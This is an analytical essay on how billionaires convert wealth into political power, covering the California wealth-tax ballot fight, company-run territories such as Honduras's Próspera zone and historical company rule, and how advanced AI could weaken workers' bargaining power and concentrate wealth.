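| Share of that income tax that must leave for the state to break even, if the loss is permanent | 49% | 10% |
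| The same, if the loss lasts 20 years | The state gains even if all leave | 38% |
| The same, if the loss lasts 5 years | The state gains even if all leave | The state gains even if all leave |

On Hoover's figures, the tax would lose money if 25 billionaires of average wealth left for good. The six announced departures involved nearly 30% of billionaires' wealth, which appears to be far more than the 10% needed.

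But the very richest Californians pay surprisingly little income tax. Boll and colleagues found from company filings that Page, Brin, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia together paid about $270 million a year on their company wealth, or 9% of what all the state's billionaires paid. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, the only Californian income tax Page and Brin paid on their Google wealth was 13 cents on a $1 salary, because they sold no shares and received no dividends. If they left, a wealth tax would raise much less, but income tax revenue would hardly change. The California Tax Foundation's *Wealth Tax Would Cost State More Than $3.5 Billion* (2026) put the cost of nine departures at $2.77 billion a year, but Boll and colleagues object that its method overstates the income tax from Page, Brin and Zuckerberg's company wealth about sixfold.

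In their scenario where Page and three others have left and Brin, Zuckerberg and another billionaire leave later, the state loses $510 million a year in income tax. Even if that loss continued forever, its present value would be about $34 billion, well below the $89 billion from the wealth tax.

Researchers also disagree about whether it is reasonable to assume a permanent loss. Boll and colleagues argue that nobody would stay away forever because of a one-time tax. The Hoover essay replies that billionaires had good reason to expect more taxes. Proposition 40 would have removed a constitutional cap on taxing financial assets, and California's "temporary" income tax increase of 2012 is still in force. This is a fair point, but another wealth tax would also raise revenue from those who stayed, which Hoover's calculation leaves out. California would do worst if widespread fear of further taxes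 kept billionaires away but the state never imposed those taxes.

California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which gives the state neutral advice, expected the tax to raise tens of billions of dollars and reduce income tax revenue by less than $1 billion a year. Those figures are consistent with a small net loss if departures were permanent. California would probably have gained money, but the $104 billion estimate looks optimistic because it allows little for lawsuits or for billionaires who successfully claimed to have moved.

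### What decided the vote?

A University of California, Berkeley poll in October found 45% of registered voters in favour of Proposition 40, 43% against and 12% undecided. If nobody else changed their mind, the undecided must have voted against it by almost five to one. This fits the idea that heavy advertising swung the result, but undecided voters often choose "no" on ballot measures anyway, because that keeps things as they are.

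The campaign had to persuade only about 3% of voters in order to change the outcome. That is more than heavy advertising usually achieves in elections between candidates, but advertising probably matters more for a new tax, which has no party label to guide voters. The rival measures also hurt the union before the advertising began. Kiernan (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *California Voters Pass Ban on Wealth Taxes* that they forced the union to spend most of its available funds on gathering signatures. It then had little left to answer claims that the tax was a step towards taxing ordinary people's retirement accounts.

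The whole effort cost nearly $400 million, about 0.4% of what the drafters expected the tax to raise. These billionaires may have given so much more than political donors usually do because they knew roughly what losing would cost them, while most donors are unsure what they will gain.

Fear that the rich would leave influenced both voters and politicians. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed the tax because he thought it would drive rich people away. ABC News' *California voters reject measure to tax the wealth of billionaires* (2026) reports that Planned Parenthood and the state medical association also opposed it, because they worried about the budget and how the state would divide the money. This fear gives billionaires structural power, which can work even if few of them would really leave. The campaign money presumably made the threat more prominent, so the effects of the money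 and the threat are hard to separate.

Voters may also have disliked this particular tax. The same electorate approved a tax on high incomes (LAist, *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures*, 2026), so it was not opposed to taxing the rich in general. In 2022 Californians rejected an income tax increase on people earning over $2 million by about 58% to 42%. Newsom opposed that measure too, but its supporters outspent its opponents. About 7 in 10 voters aged 65 or over opposed Proposition 40, while most of those under 30 supported it. This age gap might reflect either a considered judgement or the advertisements about retirement savings.

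Newsom had opposed state wealth taxes for years before this campaign, so the billionaires' money does not explain his position. Without that money, Proposition 40 would have had a good chance of passing, though a narrow defeat was still quite possible. The case that billionaires changed the result is stronger for Proposition 42, which passed by less than 3 points. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) reports that billionaires got the measure onto the ballot and gave $159 million to support it. Without them, it would almost certainly not have existed.

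Proposition 42 stops legislators, including those who said they liked the idea of a wealth tax but not Proposition 40, from passing even a better-designed one on their own. Voters can still repeal it by amending the state constitution again, which takes a simple majority. Proposition 40 was also a constitutional amendment, and ABC News reports that its supporters plan to propose another tax in 2028 if they think patients still lack protection.

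## What happens when a company or its investors govern a territory?

A billionaire who moves from California to Florida or buys a Caribbean passport still lives under a government run by other people, but a few investors would rather start their own. Peter Thiel, who has funded several attempts, wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed "that freedom and democracy are compatible" and urged libertarians to look for an escape from politics.

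These projects rest on at least four separate claims: that governments improve when they compete for residents, that a poor country can import good rules, that people who meet online can found a state, and that a territory's owners should run it. Critics tend to treat the projects as a single ideology, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in a 2022 essay that people can want new self-governing communities without accepting the political theory that often comes with them.

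### The arguments for new governments

The economist Charles Tiebout argued in 1956 that families choose between suburbs much as shoppers choose between goods. People willing to pay for good schools move to a town that has them, so towns have to provide what residents want even if nobody votes. His model assumes that people know what every town offers and can move freely. It also assumes that everyone lives on dividends, so nobody has to find a new job when they move.

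Patri Friedman, a former Google engineer, applied this idea to countries. He sees government as an industry with very little competition, because a new entrant has to win an election or a revolution, and customers who want to switch have to leave their homes. He proposed cities on floating platforms, where unhappy residents could detach their houses and sail to a different government. Nobody has built one, and Friedman now runs Pronomos Capital, a fund that invests in new cities on land.

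The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson disputes the idea that freedom to leave makes a ruler accountable. In *Private Government* (2017), which is mainly about employers, she calls a government private if the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that it consider their interests. Workers can quit, but most then go to another boss with similar powers. She compares the argument that people can leave to arguing that Mussolini was not a dictator, since Italians could emigrate.

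In 2009 Paul Romer, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued that poor countries stayed poor largely because of bad rules, which are hard to reform because powerful people benefit from them. He proposed that a government set aside empty land for a "charter city" with better rules, and that people choose whether to move there. Romer wanted a respected foreign state to administer the city, because he thought investors would not trust promises from a government that had broken them before.

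Supporters point to Hong Kong, Singapore, Shenzhen and Dubai, which are good evidence that different rules can make a place rich. But public authorities ran all four, so they provide little evidence about government by a company. In *Crack-Up Capitalism* (2023), the historian Quinn Slobodian counts more than 5,400 special zones and argues that many investors like such places because they offer capitalism without much democracy. Dubai, for example, relies on migrant workers who have no political rights. Romer's answer was that people would move to a charter city only if they preferred it to the alternatives. That is a serious argument when the alternative is extreme poverty, but it doesn't apply to people already living nearby.

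Balaji Srinivasan, a technology investor, proposes a "network state" that would begin, before it has any land, as "a highly aligned online community with a capacity for collective action". Its members would then buy property together in many countries and eventually persuade existing governments to recognise them as a state. Buterin liked much of this, but questioned why a founder should have such a central role and worried that only the wealthy would benefit. Buying land also does not give the owner the right to govern it. That right stays with the state, so a network state would need recognition from the governments that would lose the most by granting it.

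The most radical proposal comes from Curtis Yarvin, a programmer and political writer. In 2008 he proposed replacing countries with thousands of small ones, "each governed by its own joint-stock corporation without regard to the residents' opinions". Shareholders would choose the chief executive, and residents who disliked how they were governed could move. Yarvin argues that a company would treat residents well because mistreatment would drive them away and reduce the value of its land.

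This is, by design, private government in Anderson's sense. It also gives the company no financial reason to look after people who cost more than they produce. Yarvin recognised the problem and suggested confining such people permanently in virtual reality.

### What does it cost to leave?

All of these proposals rely to some degree on residents being able to leave. An example with mostly invented numbers shows how much protection this gives someone who has settled down.

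A nurse buys a flat in a company-run city for $150,000, using $30,000 of savings and a $120,000 loan. The company then introduces a charge of $1,000 a year on every home. Future buyers will have to pay it too, so they offer less for her flat. At 5% interest, paying $1,000 a year forever costs the same as $20,000 today, so the flat's price falls to $130,000.

If the nurse sells, an agent and lawyers take 6%, or $7,800. After repaying the loan, she has $2,200 left of her original $30,000. Moving costs $2,000, and three months without her $1,500 monthly salary cost $4,500, so she ends up $4,300 in debt. She loses the $20,000 whether she stays or goes, and leaving costs her another $14,300.

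A tenant with the same job is in a better position. Moving costs the tenant $6,500, equivalent to about $325 a year, so the company could take up to that much each year before leaving became worthwhile.

The company might hold back if it has more flats to sell, because buyers who have seen one surprise charge will expect another. This matters a lot to a company with thousands of empty plots, and much less once it has sold them. The charge itself does not directly make the unsold flats less profitable, because the company gets back in yearly payments whatever it loses on the price.

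The freedom to leave therefore gives much more protection to people deciding whether to come than to people who have already bought a home. A written limit on charges would help the nurse if an independent court would enforce it or if she could vote out anyone who tried to change it.

### How Honduras created its zones

Honduras went further than any other country in trying these ideas. Porfirio Lobo became president after a 2009 coup, and his chief of staff saw a talk by Romer and invited him to help. Congress changed the constitution in 2011 to allow charter cities. Romer expected to chair a commission that would ensure the process was honest, and Charter Cities' *Honduras Update Dec 2011* (2011) lists him and four others as provisional members, serving until the president appointed all nine.

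Romer resigned in 2012 after learning that officials had negotiated with a private company without telling him. Officials replied that the commission had never existed, according to *Prospectus On Próspera*, a detailed 2021 account by Astral Codex Ten. Both versions may be true if the president never completed the appointments. After Romer left, Honduras also dropped the idea of using a foreign state as guarantor, and private companies took over that role.

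In October 2012 the Supreme Court ruled the charter city law unconstitutional. Two months later Congress removed the four judges in the court's constitutional chamber who had voted against it (Tercera Información's *Honduras* (2026), a report hostile to the zones). Congress then passed a revised amendment and, in September 2013, a law creating Zones for Employment and Economic Development, or ZEDEs. Erick Brimen's *Honduras Próspera* stresses that 102 of 128 deputies voted for it and that the Supreme Court, by then with new judges, upheld it unanimously.

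Brimen, a Venezuelan-born financier, co-founded Honduras Próspera Inc. in 2017 to build the first zone, on the Caribbean island of Roatán. The zone law was already four years old, so his investors did not buy its passage. But the removal of the judges makes it harder to argue that Honduras freely agreed to the zones through its normal constitutional process.

The zone began with 58 acres between a fishing village and a golf course. Perdomo reports in *ZEDE Próspera* that it has since taken in more than four million square metres, about 3% of the island. Its backers include Pronomos and Thiel, and the company has raised over $166 million.

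### Who makes the rules in Próspera?

The Próspera zone can write most of its own commercial, tax and building rules. Its charter limits income tax to 10%, and 12% of its tax revenue goes to the Honduran state. Honduran criminal law still applies there, and the zone has no army and cannot issue passports.

Everyone who enters Próspera has to accept an "Agreement of Coexistence" recognising the zone's authority. Residents also pay an annual fee, which Próspera now lists as $130. In 2021 it was $260 for Hondurans and $1,300 for foreigners.

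A nine-member council passes the zone's rules. The company chooses four members, and residents are supposed to elect the other five, including the technical secretary, who is the zone's chief executive. But NACLA's *A Private Government in Honduras Moves Forward* explains that two of those five seats belonged to landowners until August 2025, or until the zone had 10,000 residents. Landowners got one vote for each square metre they owned, and tenants got no vote for those seats.

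Residents of Próspera can vote only after the zone reaches "high population density", according to Impunity Observer. Próspera ZEDE's *Text of PZ Amended Charter* (2026) originally set the threshold at 35 permanent inhabitants per square kilometre, which is 140 people for an area of four square kilometres. The number of inhabitants required rises as the zone takes in more land, so the company can delay elections by adding empty plots.

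Elections would not give residents control of the charter either. Amending it takes two thirds of the council, or six votes. Residents elect at most five members, so the company's four can block any change.

The Committee for the Adoption of Best Practices sits above the council and can reject the zone's rules and dismiss its technical secretary. Honduras Próspera Inc.'s *Claimants’ Memorial* (2025), a legal filing for the investors' side, argues that this committee kept the zone under state control. The president appointed the first 21 members and Congress approved them in 2014, but since then the committee has filled its own vacancies. A newly elected government therefore could not replace its members, so the committee provides only weak democratic oversight.

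The company also proposes the technical secretary until the zone reaches high density. The first, Tristan Monterroso, owned a small stake in the company, which he put in a blind trust. The zone law let the technical secretary sign agreements with investors that bound all of Honduras.

Disputes over contracts and property must go to arbitration. The default provider, the Próspera Arbitration Center, is suing Honduras alongside the developer. Its arbitrators may be fair, but a homeowner challenging one of the developer's charges would have good reason to want the case heard elsewhere.

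People in Crawfish Rock, the neighbouring village, have even less say because they live outside the zone. Perdomo quotes a 74-year-old fisherman who says that "one cent doesn't stand a chance against a dollar". The company says it has supplied the village with running water and English classes, and that 40% of the community depends on Próspera. But the zone law allowed the state to expropriate land so that a zone could expand.

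### Repeal

Xiomara Castro won the presidency in November 2021 after promising to abolish the zones. On 21 April 2022 Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law and the constitutional provisions behind it, leaving the legal status of existing zones uncertain (Crowell & Moring's *A Crypto Libertarian Paradise Just Lost An Existential Battle With Honduras*). The law's repeal took effect, but Congress never completed the constitutional change.

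The investors say opposition to the zones was never popular and cite a poll in which only 3% of Castro's voters named it as a main reason for their choice. This is weak evidence, because people can strongly oppose a policy and still base their vote on jobs or corruption. The unanimous vote suggests that few politicians thought the zones worth defending.

In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the whole zone system had been unconstitutional from the start. The investors complain that Castro's allies had packed the court and that Honduran judges had never applied such a ruling retroactively. Opponents of the zones could similarly complain that Congress removed judges in 2012.

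### How a treaty can bind a later government

Congress can repeal an ordinary law when it has the votes, but an election does not cancel a state's treaty obligations. Honduras had joined CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement with the United States and several neighbours that lets American investors bring claims against the country before international arbitrators. The investors did so in December 2022 at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group.

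Wolters Kluwer's *A Local Remedies Pitfall Avoided* explains that they had not first challenged the repeal in Honduran courts. Honduras argued that they had to, but the tribunal rejected that argument in February 2025.

The investors make several arguments. They say that Honduras encouraged them to invest and then broke its promises, and that if it no longer recognises their rights in the zone, it has expropriated them without compensation. They also claim the zone's legal framework should stay in place for 50 years, which involves a less obvious chain of reasoning:

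1. The zone law promised investors at least ten years of their existing rights after any repeal.
2. Honduras then signed an investment treaty with Kuwait that, according to the investors, guaranteed the zones' legal framework for 50 years.
3. CAFTA-DR has a "most favoured nation" clause, under which Honduras must treat American investors at least as well as those from other countries.
4. So American investors should get the 50 years too.

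Fifty years is more than twelve Honduran presidential terms. The tribunal has not decided whether the argument is right.

The arbitrators could not force Honduras to bring back the zone law. Under CAFTA-DR, they can award money or the return of property, and Honduras can pay instead of returning the property. But if it refused to pay, the investors could ask courts in other ICSID member countries to seize some of its assets there. Under the treaty, voters are still free to change the law, but doing so could be very expensive.

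The investors first claimed $10.7 billion (Law360's *ICSID Tribunal Rejects Honduras’ Objection To Island City Investors’ $10B Claim* (2025)), roughly a third of Honduras's annual economic output according to Impakter's *Honduras Withdraws From ICSID Amid Investment Dispute*. In October 2025 they instead asked the tribunal to restore their rights or award $1.63 billion, about 5% of output. Their consultants estimated that the business would have been worth $1.69 billion without the repeal, and subtracted the $63.7 million it is worth now. The investors still value the full business plan at $10.6 billion, but are not seeking that amount in damages.

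Even $1.63 billion is about ten times what the company has raised, because it includes profits that the zone might have made, which are very uncertain. The company once expected 10,000 residents by 2025 and fell far short, although it blames the repeal for this.

Governments have a good reason to make binding promises, because without them investors in a country like Honduras would demand much higher returns or stay away. But while a promise about one power station leaves a future government free to change most other policies, a 50-year promise covering a territory's taxes, courts and regulations removes a large part of ordinary politics from voters' control. The investors and Honduras also amended their stability agreement on 18 November 2021, ten days before the election that Castro won.

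### Próspera in December 2026

Castro's government left ICSID in August 2024, but this did not stop a case already under way. Nasry Asfura, a conservative who took office in January 2026, signed the ICSID convention again on 6 March. Honduras's return took effect on 16 August, and the government presents it as a way to attract investment, according to Proceso Digital's *Blindadas futuras inversiones, tras vigencia del retorno de Honduras al CIADI* (2026). Civil society and Indigenous groups objected that it puts foreign capital ahead of Honduran sovereignty (IISD's *Honduras Rejoins ICSID, Deepening Exposure to Multi-Billion Dollar Claims* (2026)).

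The huge claim did not necessarily force Honduras to rejoin. Asfura wanted more foreign investment anyway, and rejoining did not end the Próspera case, which Honduras is still defending. Its lawyers argue that the dispute affects the country's essential security interests and that the investors did not set up the zone lawfully. They asked the tribunal to rule on these and other objections first, but the arbitrators refused in ICSID's *Procedural Order No 6* (2026) and will consider the objections along with the rest of the case.

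Arbitrators do not always side with investors. In October 2026 a different ICSID tribunal decided it had no jurisdiction over a $460 million claim against Honduras, according to *¡Honduras se libra de pagar $460 millones a JLL Capital* (Sarmiento, 2026).

*Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (Cruz, 2026) says the zones "remain legally void", but Próspera is still operating. In July it announced a partnership with a subsidiary of the German company Merck KGaA (*Próspera firma alianza con empresa alemana y anuncia proyectos de innovación*, La Prensa, 2026). The same month, the economy minister signed an agreement with Próspera's technical secretary that treats the zone as a partner in dealing with foreign investors. Pineda objects that the agreement legitimises an unconstitutional zone and would bring projects such as data centres to Garífuna land without consulting the people who live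 there (*Próspera*, 2026).

Other officials have been less friendly to Próspera. In September the state attorney's office filed a complaint against two people linked to the zone, and Próspera then asked for talks (El Heraldo's *Próspera propone diálogo con instituciones hondureñas tras denuncia de la PGR* (2026)).

At the start of December 2026, Próspera has the economy ministry's support but no valid zone law to operate under. The court ruling also undermined the committee that was supposed to supervise the zone. Honduras has abolished the zone on paper but has neither closed it nor clearly brought it under ordinary law.

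### A company that governed millions

Próspera is too small and too new to show what a company would do with power over a large population. The English East India Company had that power in Bengal for almost a century. Its army defeated Bengal's ruler in 1757, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect taxes from more than 20 million people. In London, £500 of stock gave a shareholder one vote in choosing the company's directors, while Bengalis had no vote.

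Drought ruined the harvests in 1769. By the traditional estimate, the famine that followed killed up to ten million people, about a third of the population, though some historians think the number was much lower. The company went on collecting taxes. Warren Hastings, who became governor in 1772, told the directors that revenue in 1771 had been higher than in 1768, before the famine, because officials had "violently" kept it up. The company also raised its dividend to 12.5%.

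This is a problem for Yarvin's theory. Bengal's taxpayers were the company's most valuable asset, so a long-term owner should have tried to keep them alive. But shareholders could sell their stock at any time, many officials wanted to make a fortune in a few years and go home, and Bengali farmers could hardly move to a territory with a different ruler.

The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million and used the opportunity to start regulating it, creating a governor-general and a Crown court in Calcutta. In 1784 a government board took control of its political decisions. Parliament ended its trading monopolies in 1813 and 1833, and the Crown took over its territories in 1858 after a major rebellion. Ending company rule took 85 years from the first serious regulation, partly because many members of Parliament owned shares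 and the state relied on the company's money.

The government still did not answer to Indians after Britain took over from the company. Another famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, under direct British rule. The problem was that Indians had no say in their government, whether a company or the British state ran it.

### American company towns

American company towns are a better comparison for most modern projects, because workers could leave and the United States was a democracy. In the 1880s, George Pullman's railway carriage company built a town near Chicago with brick houses, parks and indoor plumbing, and owned all of it.

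During the recession of 1893, the Pullman company cut wages by about a quarter but did not cut the rents many workers paid it. The workers went on strike in May 1894, and railway workers across much of the country refused to handle Pullman's carriages. President Grover Cleveland sent in federal troops, and around 30 people died in the violence. Four years later, the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that the company's charter did not allow it to own a town, so the company had to sell the houses.

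In many mining towns, losing a job also meant losing a home. When miners in Colorado went on strike in 1913, their employers evicted them. In April 1914, National Guard troops and company guards attacked the strikers' tent camp at Ludlow, and about 20 people died, including 11 children.

There is also evidence that being able to leave helped workers. The economist Price Fishback found that coal miners often moved between mines, and that company stores usually charged about the same as nearby independent shops. Mines had to compete for workers, which limited how much they could overcharge. But competition did much less to protect unions, because most mine owners opposed them and a miner who moved would often find the same restrictions.

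Federal law and the courts gradually reduced the political power of company-town owners. A 1935 federal law protected workers' right to join a union. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the US Supreme Court held that a woman could not be punished for handing out religious leaflets on a company town's pavement, because the public used the town like any other. Cars also weakened the owners' power by letting workers live further from their employer.

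### Starbase and "freedom cities"

In May 2025, people living around SpaceX's launch site in south Texas voted by 212 to 6 to create a city called Starbase. Most of them worked for SpaceX or were related to someone who did, and a SpaceX vice president ran unopposed and became mayor.

Starbase has the powers of a small Texas city, such as planning land use, issuing building permits and levying local taxes. It cannot exempt SpaceX from federal launch licensing or environmental law, and the state legislature can change its powers. Residents can vote, so it is not formally privately governed. But many of them depend on SpaceX for both their job and their home, as workers in Pullman depended on their employer. This makes it risky for them to oppose SpaceX at a council meeting.

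"Freedom cities" have no powers yet. Donald Trump proposed in 2023 to build up to ten new cities on federal land, and people connected to Próspera have since campaigned for a version with exemptions from some federal regulations. Only Congress could grant exemptions from the laws it has passed, and a later Congress could withdraw them. Unlike Próspera's investors, American investors in such a city would not be protected by an investment treaty, because they could not use one against their own government. They could sue in American courts if the government took their property, but those courts would be very unlikely to guarantee them 50 years of unchanged rules.

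## How could advanced AI turn wealth into political power?

Colorado's mine owners could evict strikers from company houses, but they still needed people to dig the coal. Governments also need workers to keep the economy going, taxpayers to fund the state, officials to carry out orders and soldiers to enforce them. Any of these groups can make trouble for a ruler by refusing to cooperate.

In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp, a German nationalist politician, took over Berlin with a few thousand soldiers and drove out the elected government. The unions called a general strike, and up to 12 million workers joined. Senior civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not release money to him. He gave up after four days. Taxpayers can have similar power. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, but had to recall it in 1640 because he needed taxes for a war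 with Scotland.

Labour gives people bargaining power only if they can withhold it and survive the consequences. Enslaved people and Soviet workers had almost no political rights, even though slave owners and Soviet planners relied completely on their work.

Advanced AI could take away the bargaining power that most people get from their labour. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describes labour as something valuable that everybody has and nobody can confiscate. If AI systems can do all economically useful work, most people will have nothing comparable to offer.

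AI can weaken workers' bargaining position even if it does their jobs less well than they do. In 1981 about 13,000 US air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them, and supervisors and military controllers kept enough planes flying to outlast the union. An employer could similarly fire striking accountants or programmers and keep operating with a mediocre AI substitute.

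Some workers will keep their leverage for longer. A strike by a few thousand data-centre electricians or chip-factory technicians could do a lot of damage until robots can do their jobs. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists bargain jointly over the information that AI companies train on. Withholding this information may be a weaker threat than it used to be. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that companies now improve their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts hard problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This requires well-designed problems more than new human writing.

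### Who could starve the government of money?

Suppose taxes on labour provide half of a state's revenue and all workers pay the same amount. If 40% of workers stop paying in protest, the state loses 20% of its revenue, which few governments could ignore. If labour provides only 5% of revenue, the same protest costs the state 2%.

In the second state, the power to withhold money moves to whoever pays the rest of the revenue. If AI companies provide 60% of that state's revenue and the largest of them pays a quarter of this, its departure would cost the state 15% of its revenue. That one company could then threaten the government with a loss more than seven times as large as 40% of the workforce could. Lindblom described this kind of structural power, but here far fewer owners hold it, and there is no large group of taxpayers to balance them.

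The United States is much closer to the first state. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than four fifths of federal revenue in fiscal year 2025, although part of the income tax fell on investment income.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that governments and companies invest in people largely because it pays. A state that is funded by taxes gains from schools, roads and fair courts because they help its citizens earn more. A company that needs scarce engineers offers them high salaries and free meals. Once AI does the work, neither gets a return on these investments, so both have a reason to stop making them.

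Drago and Laine compare the intelligence curse to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Many such countries are rentier states, which receive substantial rents, or income from owning something scarce, from abroad. Ross's *Politics of the resource curse* credits Mahdavy with giving the term this modern meaning in 1970. Oil provides about 75% of the Saudi government's revenue, and the government can collect it whether or not most Saudis are productive. Drago and Laine expect the intelligence curse to be worse, because an oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, and oil eventually runs out.

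But oil states vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received a little over $8,000 per person per year in resource income between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat ruled each country for decades. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109.

Eibl and Hertog note in *From Rents to Welfare* that scholars disagree about whether oil rulers will buy off their people with generous welfare or neglect them, and that surprisingly few researchers have tested either claim. They argue that rulers share the money when they fear a movement that could overthrow them, such as the Marxist-led rebellion that Oman's sultans faced in the 1960s and 1970s.

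This explanation makes the oil comparison less reassuring than Oman's record suggests. If rulers are generous because they fear revolt, a ruler whose AI systems could prevent any revolt would have less reason to be generous.

Researchers also disagree about whether oil damages democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that growing dependence on oil and minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that the harm began in the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies and started collecting the profits. If they are right, the harm depends largely on who receives the income. Private owners currently receive most of the profit from AI, so a government could live off that profit only if it taxed AI companies heavily or took them over.

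Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund holds more than $1.7 trillion, over $300,000 per citizen. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and Drago and Laine cite research showing that countries with fairly strong democracies tended to avoid the political damage oil did elsewhere. This is good news for rich democracies that are about to receive a lot of AI income. But oil provides only about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue, and Norway still needs its people to work. There is no precedent for a democracy that doesn't need its people to work.

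### Turning money into work

At present, rich people often struggle to get what they want done, even when they can afford it. Talented people are rare and hard for outsiders to recognise, and many of them care about things other than money. Large organisations are also hard to coordinate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon employs about 1.5 million. A sufficiently capable AI worker would remove most of these limits, since an owner could copy it as many times as the available compute allowed.

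Advanced AI could let political donors buy far more work with the same money. The $486 million that Elon Musk gave in the 2026 cycle would employ about 6,000 campaign staff for a year at $80,000 each. If an equally able AI worker cost $1 an hour, a price made up for illustration, the same money would buy as many hours as about 234,000 full-time staff work in a year. AI workers could study every district, draft bills for friendly legislators and look for embarrassing facts about unfriendly ones. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, gives the hypothetical example of lobbying campaigns tailored to each member of Congress.

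The effect on votes might still be small. Extra advertising already does little, and voters may give the hundredth personal message no more attention than the tenth. 80,000 Hours concedes that people's defences against manipulation may already be quite good. Opponents could use AI as well, so a billionaire would gain most on issues with no organised opposition, such as the technical banking rules that few voters follow.

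### Will capital matter more after AI?

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit unless wars or heavy taxes interrupt it. They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital, meaning tools, buildings, software and everything else productive apart from labour, has always needed workers. A worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As owners accumulated more capital, each unit of it earned less, while workers became more valuable and wages rose.

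Suppose the owners of capital in an economy hold $100 billion of it and earn 8% a year, or $8 billion. They then double their capital to $200 billion. If there are too few workers to use the added capital and the return falls to 3%, the owners' income would drop to $6 billion. If robots can do the workers' jobs, the return might fall only to 5%, and the owners' income would rise to $10 billion. Trammell and Patel expect AI to move the world from the first situation to the second, until nearly all income goes to the owners of capital.

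Wealth is distributed much less equally than wages. On the 0-to-100 Gini scale of inequality, US income before redistribution is estimated at 42 and wealth at 75. The figure for publicly traded shares is over 90, and 42% of Americans own none. The poorest half of Americans have about half of their wealth in real estate, typically their own homes, which would contribute little to an automated economy. If everyone in such an economy saved at the same rate and earned the same return, the Gini figure for income might settle at around 95. The highest on record for any country is 63, in South Africa.

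They expect it to rise further, because rich people save more and can invest in fast-growing private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a lot but doubts that it would reach 100%. A 100% share would require either that people have no advantage over machines at any task, even a comparative one, or that investment stays profitable forever, however much capital already exists. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete. If savers want a 4% annual return, a machine that loses 5% of its value each year has to earn 9%, while one that loses 25% because a better model has replaced it has to earn 29%.

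Workers would lose much of their bargaining power long before their share of income reached zero, which Albrecht is probably right to call an extreme case. If that share fell from 60% to 30%, which Albrecht's argument allows, a typical government would have to rely much more on owners for its revenue. For politics, whether strikes and tax revolts can still do damage matters more than whether wages eventually disappear.

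### When does a lead keep growing?

A rich owner gets richer in any growing economy, but pulls further ahead of others only if the owner's fortune grows faster as it gets larger.

Let W be an owner's wealth, and suppose it follows the equation dW/dt = aW², with a = 0.1. The percentage growth rate is then aW, so a fortune twice as large grows at twice the rate. Solving the equation gives W(t) = 1/(1/W₀ − at), where W₀ is the starting fortune. The table compares fortunes that start at 2 and 1 under this rule and under exponential growth of 10% per period.

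| Periods passed | Growth rises with size | Ratio | Equal exponential growth | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 and 1 | 2 | 2 and 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.33 and 1.25 | 2.7 | 2.44 and 1.22 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 and 1.67 | 6 | 2.98 and 1.49 | 2 |

Under the first rule, the larger fortune would be infinite after five periods, so no real fortune could follow that rule for long. The rule only illustrates how quickly a modest lead can become huge.

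The rule requires increasing returns for each owner, not just for the economy as a whole. Suppose instead that growth depends on the two owners' combined wealth, perhaps because AI discoveries quickly spread to everyone. Each fortune's growth rate is then 0.1 times the total. After two periods the fortunes reach 5 and 2.5, so both grow much faster than in the table, but the ratio between them is still 2.

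Even if AI makes the economy grow explosively, one company or person would end up owning nearly everything only if it could keep its advantage to itself. 80,000 Hours describes one way this might happen, which it calls speculative. A company would automate AI research, use the improved AI to do still better research, and keep the results private for long enough to outgrow the rest of the world.

Even without a secret breakthrough, a smaller advantage in investment returns could still matter over a lifetime. If the richest investors earn 8% a year and others earn 5%, the ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 25 years. Piketty thought something close to this was already happening.

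### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tries to take it. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without human workers, officials, soldiers and artists. Competition pushes each organisation to replace some of these people with AI, and each replacement may be sensible on its own. Over time, organisations become less responsive to people because they need them less.

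The changes also reinforce each other. A company that has replaced its workers can use its profits to lobby for laws that suit automated companies, and AI-written media can persuade people that those laws benefit the public. Kulveit and colleagues do not assume that the rich will stay in charge. Owners who make decisions themselves might lose to those who leave them to AI, until no human is really in control.

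Hadshar describes how this could look in the United States. Elections continue, but parties choose their candidates with the help of AI systems that favour the technology companies that built them. Nobody has a job, so candidates compete over who will offer the most generous state payments, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and what to invest in.

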